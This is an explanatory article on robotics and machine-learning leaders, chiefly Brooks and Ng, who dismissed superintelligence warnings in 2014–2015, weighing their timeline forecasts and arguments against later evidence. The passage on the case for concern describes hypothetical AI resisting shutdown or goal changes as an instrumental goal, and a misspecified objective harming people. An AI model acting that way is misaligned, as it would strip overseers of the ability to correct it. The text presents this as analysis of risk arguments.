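# Robotics and machine-learning leaders who dismissed fears of superintelligence, 2014–2015

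## The warnings of 2014 and the people who answered them

Superintelligence means a machine that outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Nobody had built one in 2014, and nobody knew how to. That year, several prominent people, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, warned in public that researchers might one day build one and that it could endanger humanity. Some of the people who made robots and learning software, or who ran companies that did, answered that the fear was misplaced. The best known of these responses are an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a comparison with overpopulation on Mars by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, and the long disagreement with Musk by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook. "The builders" here means Brooks, Ng, Zuckerberg and the researchers who argued alongside them,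 although Zuckerberg runs a company and is not an AI researcher.

Human-level AI, a lower threshold than superintelligence, also matters to the debate. It is a machine that can do roughly every intellectual task a person can. Forecasters usually give dates for human-level AI, but they define it differently, so a date means little without the definition used.

Deep learning, the technique of training artificial neural networks on data, was the advance that set off the debate. Such a network is a program made up of many layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. In the most common form of training, engineers show the network many examples and adjust the weights slightly each time, until the outputs are close to the right answers. A network trained on enough pictures of dogs can then recognize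 a dog in a new picture.

By 2014 this worked very well on certain tasks. Fortune China (2016) traces the wider interest in the technique to 2012, when Google Brain, a research project inside Google, showed that computers could teach themselves to recognise cats in YouTube videos. Voice control and image search on smartphones soon relied on it. Newer systems could label a photograph in English as a baby with a stuffed toy, and Brooks himself, in a passage from MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, granted that they did so much better than people in the field would have predicted. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

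Each of these systems did one kind of task. Ng told Fortune (2015) that most of them learned to map an input X to an output Y, which he called "such a narrow form of learning". Bostrom (2014), on the other side of the debate, described them in much the same way in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. He said existing programs could play chess, rank search results or transcribe speech, in many cases better than people, but lacked general intelligence.

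### The warnings

Four scientists published an early warning in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. Three were physicists, and the fourth, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, is a computer scientist and the co-author of a textbook on AI. Prompted by a new Hollywood film about intelligent machines, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) argued in their article, *Stephen Hawking*, against dismissing the idea as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the matter.

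In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked whether people could set the starting conditions of a self-improving machine so that they would survive what followed. The book went on sale in Britain in July and in the United States in September, according to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*.

Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter on 2 August 2014. "We need to be super careful with AI," he wrote. "Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) shows the tweet as posted at 10:33 in the evening. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) dates it 3 August, presumably because of a difference in time zones. Pasick also quotes a companion tweet, "Hope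 we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", an outcome Musk called "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

Musk went further on 24 October, at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) records his reply to a question from the audience. He guessed that AI was "probably" the biggest existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity, and said he was coming round to the view that there should be "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". He then said, in the line that most newspapers picked up, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is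 sure he can control the demon, and turns out to be wrong.

Hawking spoke again on 2 December, after the BBC asked him about the new software that helped him communicate, which used a basic form of AI. He praised such primitive forms of AI but warned, in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", while slow biological evolution held humans back.

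Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, also expressed concern during a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) dates the session to 28 January 2015, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes him as writing, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which he thought could be good, and to become intelligent enough to worry about "a few decades after that". He added that he did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

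These statements differed more than the headlines suggested. Gates put the danger decades away, and Musk conceded in his own Reddit session that January that "the timeframe is not immediate", as TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk warned that humanity should be concerned about this* (2015) reported. Musk wanted regulators to take an interest and more work on safety, the four scientists wanted research, and Hawking, speaking to the BBC, proposed nothing in particular. Bostrom and Russell gave the reasoning behind such warnings, which a tweet about nuclear weapons or a remark about demons leaves out.

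### The argument behind them

It has four steps.

1. Machines may come to exceed human ability. Hawking and his co-authors pointed out that no law of physics stops matter from carrying out more advanced computations than a human brain does. They also took up an idea of the mathematician Irving Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine of superhuman intelligence could improve its own design, and that the improved machine could then do the same again. This shows at most that superintelligence is possible. It does not yield a date, and when an interviewer asked for one, Bostrom answered: "Nobody knows."

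2. Machines pursue the objectives that people give them. Russell set aside any worry about machines becoming conscious. What concerned him, in the statement that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, was "the ability to make high-quality decisions". Quality has an exact sense here. A utility function U gives every possible outcome a score. For each action a, the machine works out the expected score, which is the sum over all outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o), and it takes the action with the highest total. A better machine estimates the probabilities more accurately and searches through more actions. Nothing in the procedure tests whether U was a sensible thing to maximise.

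3. A badly chosen objective makes a capable machine dangerous. Suppose that a machine can affect n quantities and that its objective mentions only k of them, with k smaller than n. Changing any of the others costs it nothing. If pushing one of those to an extreme gains even a little on the quantities that count, the best plan by the machine's own measure is to push, and people lose something that they cared about and forgot to mention. A system with orders to raise a factory's output, and no orders about the river beside it, would have no reason to spare the river. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, which might use the atoms in human bodies as raw material. The goal is harmless in a feeble machine. It becomes lethal only with enough ability behind it.

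4. Such a machine may be hard to correct. If people switched off the paperclip machine there would be fewer paperclips, so preventing them from doing so would serve its goal. Giving it a different goal would have the same effect on the number of paperclips, and so the machine would have the same reason to resist. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) extends the point to almost any objective. More resources, greater ability and protection against outside changes help with nearly everything, and philosophers call such things instrumental goals: a machine would seek them for the sake of whatever else it was after.

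The fourth step rested on reasoning alone in 2014, because no machine could yet form a plan about its own off switch. Bostrom supported it with an analogy to gorillas and chimpanzees. They are stronger than people and might like to stop us from taking their territory, but they cannot, because people can anticipate what the apes will do. He doubted that the apes would fare much better even if every human had an off switch on the back of the neck.

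### The builders and their machines

The people who objected to these warnings were building much simpler machines. Rodney Brooks had run MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for a decade and co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and the PackBot, which disarms roadside bombs. *The Pransky interview* (Pransky, 2015) reports that iRobot had sold more than 12 million household robots by 2015. By then Brooks had moved to Rethink Robotics, a Boston company he founded in 2008. It sold Baxter, a factory robot that stopped when it bumped into someone and that a worker could train to do simple tasks, such as placing parts in a box. In the autumn of 2014, when Musk spoke of demons, Brooks was telling audiences that the world might have too few robots, according to MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014).

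Andrew Ng taught machine learning at Stanford University and co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, which offers university courses online. In 2014 he became chief scientist of Baidu, China's largest search company, which had more than 600 million monthly mobile users by 2016 (*Andrew Ng, chief scientist, Chinese search giant Baidu*). His laboratory in Sunnyvale, California, developed deep learning for use in products and built a speech-recognition system called Deep Speech.

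Zuckerberg's company, which made its money from advertising on a social network, had recently set up an AI laboratory under Yann LeCun. LeCun had helped develop the neural networks on which deep learning is based, so he spoke about the technique with an authority that Zuckerberg lacked. Musk also had some involvement in the business. He and Zuckerberg had both invested in Vicarious, a start-up that hoped to build an artificial brain able to think like a person, and Musk had told CNBC that he invested to "keep an eye on" the field.

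### The replies

Brooks published his essay on Rethink Robotics' website on 10 November 2014, according to *Some AI items* (2014), a blog post from that December. The robotics news site Robohub reprinted it a day later, and its copy, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), is the one most readers now find. The technology magazine Motherboard said that he had made an excellent case, and that it was ironic that his own company was developing a machine that could put people out of work.

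The computer scientist Jaron Lanier joined him within days, in a long talk to Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss large questions. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) took Musk and Hawking as its starting point. The following month Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University who also ran an AI start-up, took a middle position in the Wall Street Journal with *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, of which a summary survives. Early in 2015 Ng gave an interview for Fusion's *The case against killer robots* (2015), and by March the members of an online forum were arguing over his remarks in a thread titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI").

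| Date | Who replied | Gist of the reply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2014 | Rodney Brooks, Rethink Robotics | AI is a tool, and malevolent AI is most likely centuries away | Robohub |
| 14 November 2014 | Jaron Lanier, computer scientist | The techniques are useful; the myth of a superior artificial being does harm | Lanier |
| 2 December 2014 | Rollo Carpenter, maker of the chatbot Cleverbot | Full AI will come within decades, but people will stay in charge for a good while | BBC |
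| December 2014 | Gary Marcus, New York University | The existential threat is many decades off; automated systems need proper control now | Marcus |
| January 2015 | Brooks again, in an essay for Edge | Observers mistake a machine's performance for competence | MIRI |
| By 27 February 2015 | Andrew Ng, Baidu | No realistic path leads from present work to the machines that people fear | Fusion |
| By March 2015 | Ng again | The worry resembles a worry about overpopulation on Mars | *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* |

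Zuckerberg is missing from the table because his first known reply was private. On 19 November 2014, nine days after Brooks's post, he had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, where he, LeCun, a second researcher from the laboratory and two other Facebook executives tried to talk Musk out of his fears. The public learned of the dinner only in June 2018, when Metz described it in the New York Times with LeCun as a named witness. Zuckerberg and Musk did not quarrel publicly until July 2017.

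The replies mix several claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that human-level AI is a very long way off and that deep learning has not brought it much closer. The second is that a machine can endanger humanity only if it has intentions of its own. The third is that nobody can do useful work on the safety of such machines so long before they exist. The fourth is that public warnings do harm, because they waste effort and turn people against a technology that would benefit them. The fifth is that people who build AI systems judge the danger better than physicists, philosophers and entrepreneurs from other industries.

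## How far off is human-level AI? The builders' estimates and their record

Brooks and Ng both thought a machine that turns against people was extremely distant, but neither put a date on the broader prospect of human-level AI.

In the essay that Robohub reprinted, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Such a machine, he wrote, would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than ours, and enough insight into people to outwit them, which would take "most likely, centuries". He also predicted that if engineers were "spectacularly lucky", the next 30 years, to 2044, would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard".

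Ng was vaguer, telling Fusion that some AI might turn evil "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands," and that he did not know. He did not say whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years, which his interviewer had asked, but he said that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas" from those of the day.

Strictly, these estimates are not for human-level AI, since a machine could match people at every intellectual task and bear them no ill will. But the reasons behind the estimates mostly concern general ability, and anyone can check those reasons against what engineers have built since.

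### Why they expected a long wait

Brooks was arguing against people who extrapolate from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He thought faster chips would make deep learning better at what it already did but would not by themselves produce understanding.

Brooks's favourite comparison was with flight. People had built winged aircraft for over a hundred years before Russ Tedrake and others at MIT got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped a little, but the main advance was working out the mathematics of a stalling wing, which took decades of thought. He considered each item on his list much harder than landing on a branch.

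He also pointed to attempts to give machines common sense. By his count, Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down millions of logical sentences about how the world works. At MIT, Pushpinder Singh asked the public to contribute everyday facts through a website, and his software extracted millions of relationships from their entries. Other researchers found both collections useful, but no system built on them had gained even a simple understanding of the world.

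Some people hoped to avoid the problem by simulating a human brain. Brooks said that if someone simulated a simple worm's brain and reproduced all of the worm's behaviour, he "might start to believe" that a simulation of the human cortex had some chance of success within 50 years. This is a fair test of brain simulation, but it has no bearing on a machine that works in some other way.

Ng's reason was that programs needed far more data than people to learn. Programs that translated between English and Chinese had gone through nearly every text that existed in both languages, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn by a very different method. If the texts run out while the programs still lag, somebody has to invent a better way of learning to close the gap.

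Both men thought that some essential idea was missing. That is a good reason to doubt anyone who predicts the date of human-level AI from a chart of computer speeds, but it may not be a reason to say "centuries".

### The study of 95 predictions

Brooks cited Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) to show how little anyone knew about when human-level AI would come. The study used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, turned each of the 95 into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the named year if the forecaster gave it a 50% chance. Armstrong and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they labelled "expert" with the 33 they labelled "non-expert".

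The experts' dates were often 50 years apart. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which contradicts the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

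Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because people develop good judgement where they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive. They also separated "grind", where enough work and money will get there, from "insight", where someone must have a new idea. Project managers can estimate grind reasonably well, but proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture, needs insight, and no mathematician can say when someone will do it. They therefore rejected forecasts like "Moore's law, hence AI" unless the forecaster could show that no new insight was necessary. On that point they agreed with Brooks, although both of their institutes worried about advanced AI.

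Brooks reported that the predictions of experts and non-experts did not differ, that forecasters had a "strong bias" towards dates 15 to 25 years away, and that most predictions so far had been wrong. He overstated the last two. The paper called the clustering of the expert predictions "weak evidence", and it counted only 15 failures among the 95 predictions, because most of the predicted years had not yet arrived.

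The finding about experts was a mistake, though Rodney Brooks could not have known it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, looked in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet for a column separating experts from non-experts and found none. One column recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Sixty-two predictions had that entry, the same number that had been attributed to experts. The entry covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts, so experts who gave reasons were counted as non-experts. Five people, including Brooks, were counted in both groups.

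Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* and attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data. Armstrong sorted the predictions again, this time by the forecasters' occupations, and warned that the data were "incredibly sparse".

| Who made the prediction | Share expecting human-level AI in 10–25 years | Share expecting it in more than 75 years |
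|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The correction weakens Brooks's citation but slightly strengthens his case, because ordinary AI researchers did expect a longer wait than the enthusiasts who were trying to build general AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows the same gap after its editors cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates and other doubtful entries. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date by which human-level AI was considered more likely than not was 2051 for AI researchers and 2033 for researchers on general AI. Even the later date is much sooner than "centuries" away, though the groups were small, with 16 and 13 people respectively.

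### From "no one knows" to "centuries"

Brooks concluded from the study that "no one knows, they just guess". Armstrong and Sotala concluded nearly the same thing, that everybody should be much less certain about any date. But this applies to late dates as much as early ones, including the one Brooks used the study to support. His forecast was one of the more unusual ones, since only seven of the 95 predictions lay beyond 2100.

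Some arithmetic shows how much his confidence required. If human-level AI depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year until it does, and there is an even chance of it within 200 years, then the chance of it within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/200). That is about 10% for 30 years and 16% for 50 years. So even someone who expects to wait two centuries should allow a one-in-ten chance that it happens within a 30-year career.

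Brooks would probably object to assuming a single breakthrough, with some justification, since he listed several. If there are instead five, each of which must be finished before the next can start, and the chance of completing all five within 200 years is again even, then the chance of completing them within 30 years drops below one in a thousand. The dispute about dates therefore depends on how many ideas are missing and whether they must come in order. Brooks gave reasons to think that several were missing but none to think that they must come in order, and he also wrote that the time scale of AI was "a completely open question".

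Four years later he himself gave a good argument against very long forecasts. Speaking to Russ Roberts for Econlib (2018), he endorsed Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. One of his examples was the original Star Trek. It was set three or four hundred years in the future, but real computers had far surpassed the starship's by the 1990s.

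In the same interview, Brooks explained why he could not argue with Bostrom. He said that Isaac Newton, if shown an iPhone, would have no idea what it could not do and might wonder whether it turned lead into gold. According to Brooks, people who predict superintelligence are in Newton's position, so they answer every objection by saying that the machine will be too clever for it. This is a reasonable complaint about a style of argument, but anyone who cannot know the limits of a future machine also has no way to know that it is centuries away.

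In a later essay, *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Brooks shortened his horizon, which made his claim much easier to defend. He wrote that there would be neither benevolent nor malevolent AI "in the next few decades", meaning AI with any internal understanding of those words.

### Was the date the real dispute?

People who worried about superintelligence generally did not expect it soon. In November 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, answered critics who thought the case for concern rested on Moore's law. He denied that he or Bostrom expected human-level AI in about 20 years, and pointed to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists that Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. The scientists' median estimates, which assumed that nothing seriously disrupted science, were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. The survey defined human-level AI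 as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 of the 100 scientists approached replied, so the medians are rough, and the 71 who did not reply may have found the question silly.

Muehlhauser then said that he and Bostrom would put more probability on later years than these scientists did. The dates estimated by these two leading advocates of concern therefore fell somewhere between those of the most-cited people in the field and those of Brooks. AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* also points to mid-century, putting the 50% date in surveys from around that time between 2040 and 2050.

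Muehlhauser wanted safety work to begin at once because he thought the problem was harder than climate change and would need several decades of preparation. If that preparation takes 30 years and human-level AI is 40 years off, there is little time to spare. There would be plenty if it were 300 years off, so Brooks's estimate would matter a good deal if it were right. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether human-level AI would arrive around the middle of this century or in a later one. Brooks and Ng spent much of their effort arguing that dangerous machines were not imminent, but Muehlhauser had not claimed that they were.

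### What happened to the reasons

The reasons are easier to check than the dates, because they named particular things that machines could not do.

Ng's premise about translation still holds. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, complains that language models need far more examples than any child does, so many that training a new model costs billions of dollars. (A language model is a deep network trained to predict the next word of a text, which people then use to answer questions, write or translate.) But companies built machines that produce fluent language without anybody discovering how children learn so quickly. They used much more text, much bigger networks and a new network design called the transformer, which relates each word in a passage to the other words around it. The transformer was published in June 2017, so Ng was right that the algorithms of early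 2015 were not enough. Whether human-level AI needs another idea of that size, or several, is still an open question.

In 2014 Brooks granted that a network could pick out pictures of cats. But he said it did not understand what makes a cat different from a dog, or that the two are more like each other than like a salamander. He said it also could not explain how it knew something, or work out what would follow if that thing were false. A language model now gives sensible answers to all of these questions, but Brooks does not accept the answers as knowledge. He says the model has learned which words are likely to come next, and he gives a good example. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chip that relied on nonexistent library functions with very plausible names.

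Still, he had listed things that deep learning did not help with, and it has since helped enormously with most of them. He conceded something similar in January 2023 when he commented on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. He wrote that the performance of ChatGPT and similar models, "though not consistent, pushes way past the old comparisons". The item about explanation has held up best. In 2025 he forecast that the language models worth using would be those that can show which data led to which output. Google's Gemini now supplies links with its answers, but they are only a start on that.

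In 2014 he also asked about combining the kind of knowledge in Watson, IBM's question-answering program, with a robot such as Baxter. "No one is really trying," he wrote, because the difficulties were enormous. He was wrong about the lack of interest, and plenty of people are trying now. In his 2026 scorecard he says the current excitement centres on humanoid robots and on a technology that includes vision-language-action models, which turn pictures and instructions into movements. So far he has been right about the difficulty. By his account, the humanoids that companies show to visitors have a person operating them remotely, run for minutes on a battery and cannot get up after a fall.

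Robot hands are his strongest subject. He reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of a jumbled pile, but that hands with fingers have improved very slowly and machine learning has not sped up that progress. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with people's until after 2036. Some manufacturers share his caution. He quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which a start-up founder compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, likewise expects domestic robots to be "all demo and very little product".

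### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Few others in this debate have tracked their own forecasts so carefully. Many of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been too optimistic.

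| Prediction of January 2018 | His date | What he reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 and planned to reach ten |
| Driverless taxi that stops anywhere in part of a city | Not before 2032 | Waymo's service looks like this but has human helpers |
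| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Nobody has shown one |
| Robot that carries a parcel from van to front door | Demonstration not before 2025 | Nobody has shown one |
| Talking program with long-term memory of the conversation | In use by 2025 | Not achieved; "I was too optimistic" |
| Robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Nowhere near |

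Brooks deserves credit for his predictions about self-driving cars. In 2017 the heads of large companies were promising such cars within a few years. Brooks collected 20 of these promises, and none of the 18 that have fallen due came true. He was also right to doubt how independent the cars are. When the power failed across much of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. They sent so many requests for human confirmation that the staff fell behind, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

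Still, Brooks scores his own predictions, and a few of the scores are generous. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if nothing happens before the date given, which favours sceptics when a field moves slowly. He counts language models as the big thing "beyond deep learning", although he explains on the same page that they consist of deep networks with many more layers. He also says he had no idea in 2018 that they were coming.

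Brooks's treatment of taxis is not quite consistent either. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, he declared his prediction about 50 cities safe, even if cars with remote human helpers count as driverless. If they count, Waymo has come close to refuting the prediction in the next row of his table. In January 2025 he had acknowledged that San Francisco had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He stands by that prediction because the cars have remote helpers and are more selective than human drivers about where they stop.

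The larger problem with these predictions is that they compare machines with animals and small children, while human-level AI, as this debate uses the term, is about intellectual tasks. Brooks's scale runs from a lizard to a mouse, a dog and a six-year-old child. There has been little progress on that scale, and his prediction about dog-level machines may well be right. But language models did not reach these levels in order. They can write computer programs, yet they lack the continuous existence from one day to the next that Brooks requires of a machine at the level of a mouse. His best forecasts are about hands, stairs and traffic, and he missed the development in language, which is much closer to what worried Bostrom and Russell.

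### Measurements and forecasts in 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-4, from 2023, that length is about three and a half minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gives a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A system that fails half of such tasks is not a human-level AI, and machines do especially well at software. But the growth is very hard to reconcile with the view that AI is centuries away from human level in intellectual work of this kind.

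Forecasters still disagree widely. Marcus, for example, rules out human-level AI in 2026 and 2027, a much narrower claim than those Brooks and Ng made. His claim would still hold if human-level AI arrived in 2035.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives relatively slow estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Its standard is demanding, since the machine must outdo nine professionals in ten in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a machine exists and, if so, put the midpoint estimate at 2050. The tournament forecasters put it at 2047. The institute has also said recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

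By coincidence, the most-cited scientists in the survey that Muehlhauser quoted also gave the year 2050, but their machine only had to match a typical worker in most professions, including some that require manual work. Nobody has yet built either machine, so the estimates by Brooks and Ng have not been proved wrong. But a panel on the cautious side of the field now gives about a one-in-five chance to everything after 2100, including all of Brooks's "few hundred years" beyond this century.

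## Does danger require intention? Brooks's argument that AI is a tool

Brooks's estimate of "centuries" was for a malevolent machine, one that means to harm people. If a machine could endanger people without meaning to, engineers could build it without some of the inventions he thought a malevolent one required, and it might arrive sooner. Russell and two writers at MIRI made this argument in the months after his essay. They mostly agreed with his account of what robots could do in 2014 but disagreed with him about what would make one dangerous.

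### The argument of the essay

Brooks did not set out his argument in steps, but it is easy to extract them from the essay that Robohub reprinted.

1. A machine that threatened humanity would have to intend harm.
2. It would have to understand people's goals, motives and behaviour well enough to outwit them.
3. It would have to act in the physical world more skilfully than people do.
4. Deep learning can tell a computer that part of a jet engine is about to fail, but it gives a machine none of this, and no "wants" either.
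5. AI will therefore remain a tool for a very long time.

The first step matters most, and Brooks hardly argues for it. He introduces it through three films, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*, in which a computer decides that people cannot be trusted to run things and starts killing them. But two of the three fit his argument badly. Colossus is a defence computer built to prevent war. The central computer in *I, Robot* has orders to protect people and concludes that this requires taking away their freedom. In both films, the trouble starts with an instruction that sounded sensible, rather than with any hatred of people.

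Brooks's argument was stronger when it concerned his own robots. He thought the Roomba perhaps had more "volition and intention" than any other robot, because most of the others repeated a fixed routine or had a person steering them from second to second. A Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that has moved since its last run, slows down near obstacles and checks for stairs in three ways. When a sensor in its suction system picks up the sound of dirt in the air flow, the robot stops exploring and circles over the spot until the noise falls below a fixed level.

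A Roomba does not know that people exist. It treats a person as one more obstacle, whereas even a sheep knows that people are a special kind of thing. The Roomba does not connect people with the dirt it cleans up, and it does not know that houses exist.

Baxter, the factory robot, had slightly more common sense. If it dropped a part while carrying it to a box, it did not finish the movement. It was programmed with roughly the forces to expect on its arms, and when it hit a person it stopped and backed off. But nothing in its program connected the person in its way with the person who trained it.

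These examples show clearly how little such machines understood, but they are weaker evidence of safety. A Roomba that cannot tell a person from a table leg is harmless because it is light, slow and close to the floor. A lorry with the same limitation will kill someone, even though it has no intention of doing so.

### Where Brooks's view of intelligence came from

Brooks had thought about intelligence in this way since the 1980s. At the time, many AI researchers wrote programs that built a detailed internal model of a robot's surroundings and reasoned about it before moving the robot. Such robots were slow and could fail if someone moved a chair. Brooks instead built robots without a central model, using layers of simple behaviours that each connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and higher layers could override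 lower ones. He called this the subsumption architecture. His six-legged robot Genghis could walk over rough ground without a central program planning the walk.

In papers from around 1990, he concluded from this work that language and reasoning would be fairly simple to produce once a machine could see and move about. He reasoned that evolution took far longer to produce animals with those abilities than to get from those animals to people who talk and reason. Someone who believes this will think the makers of a program that labels photographs have barely started. The belief also explains why he ranks hands and a "direct understanding of the world" so high among his requirements. AI progress in the 2020s came in the opposite order, with language models becoming fluent while robot hands were still clumsy.

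"None of our AI systems have any intentionality," Brooks said in a video that The Robot Report quoted, adding that they did not have even an insect's. He said he wished they had it, but that 55 years of AI research had not produced it.

### Four meanings of "intention"

In the essay, Brooks switches freely between "intent", "volition", "sentient" and "malevolent", and once combines two of them in the phrase "sentient volitional intelligence". The words describe at least four different properties, and a machine could have one without the others.

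Brooks was surely right that nobody in 2014 knew how to build malice into a machine. But he said the same of benevolence, which makes the point much less comforting, because a machine incapable of malice would also be incapable of wishing people well. A reader in the forum thread *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* agreed that an intentionally evil AI was highly unlikely, and said that a friendly one was difficult for the same reason.

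Experience, or sentience, is the capacity to feel or perceive anything at all. Ng relied on this meaning in 2015, when he told interviewers that software was becoming more intelligent but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. The distinction is sensible, and Russell drew it too. But it reassures only those who think a machine must be sentient to be dangerous, and Ng did not argue that it must.

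The philosopher John Searle argued in a review of Bostrom's book that a machine without consciousness has no real motivation, so it cannot set out to destroy anyone. By the same reasoning, he held that Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had not literally played chess, because it was not conscious of playing.

Rob Bensinger answered Searle and Brooks together in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). He asked readers to imagine themselves trapped on a giant chessboard, with Deep Blue steering a robotic knight that could crush them. They would care which positions Deep Blue tended to bring about and how well it did so, rather than whether it met the definition of a chess player. Bensinger allowed that a machine might turn out to need consciousness in order to plan as well as a person, since nobody knows what consciousness is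 for. But people can predict what a bear will do without settling whether bears are conscious, and he thought the same would be true of a machine. He also pointed out that Searle had failed to mention that Bostrom explicitly takes no position on the matter in *Superintelligence*.

A machine has wants of its own if it has aims that nobody gave it, which a Roomba does not. Brooks seems to have had such aims in mind when he wrote of "overarching goals", and they appear in stories where a robot acquires free will and rebels.

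The robot vacuum does have some of the ability to pursue an objective effectively. It can clean the floor of an unfamiliar house without being told which way to turn. Deep Blue had a great deal of this ability, but only at chess. Brooks's early robots are among the best demonstrations that this ability does not depend on the other three. Genghis, for example, behaved as if it were trying to get somewhere but contained nothing anybody would call a desire.

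Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, lists such exchanges and labels each with the mistake he thinks the critic made. He labels the entries for both Brooks and Ng "malevolence confusion". This is a little harsh on Brooks, who was answering newspaper articles about demons and killer robots, some of which really were about malice. But the label fairly identifies a limit of his argument. If effectively pursuing an objective is enough to make a machine dangerous, the danger may not be centuries away even if malice is.

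### Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"

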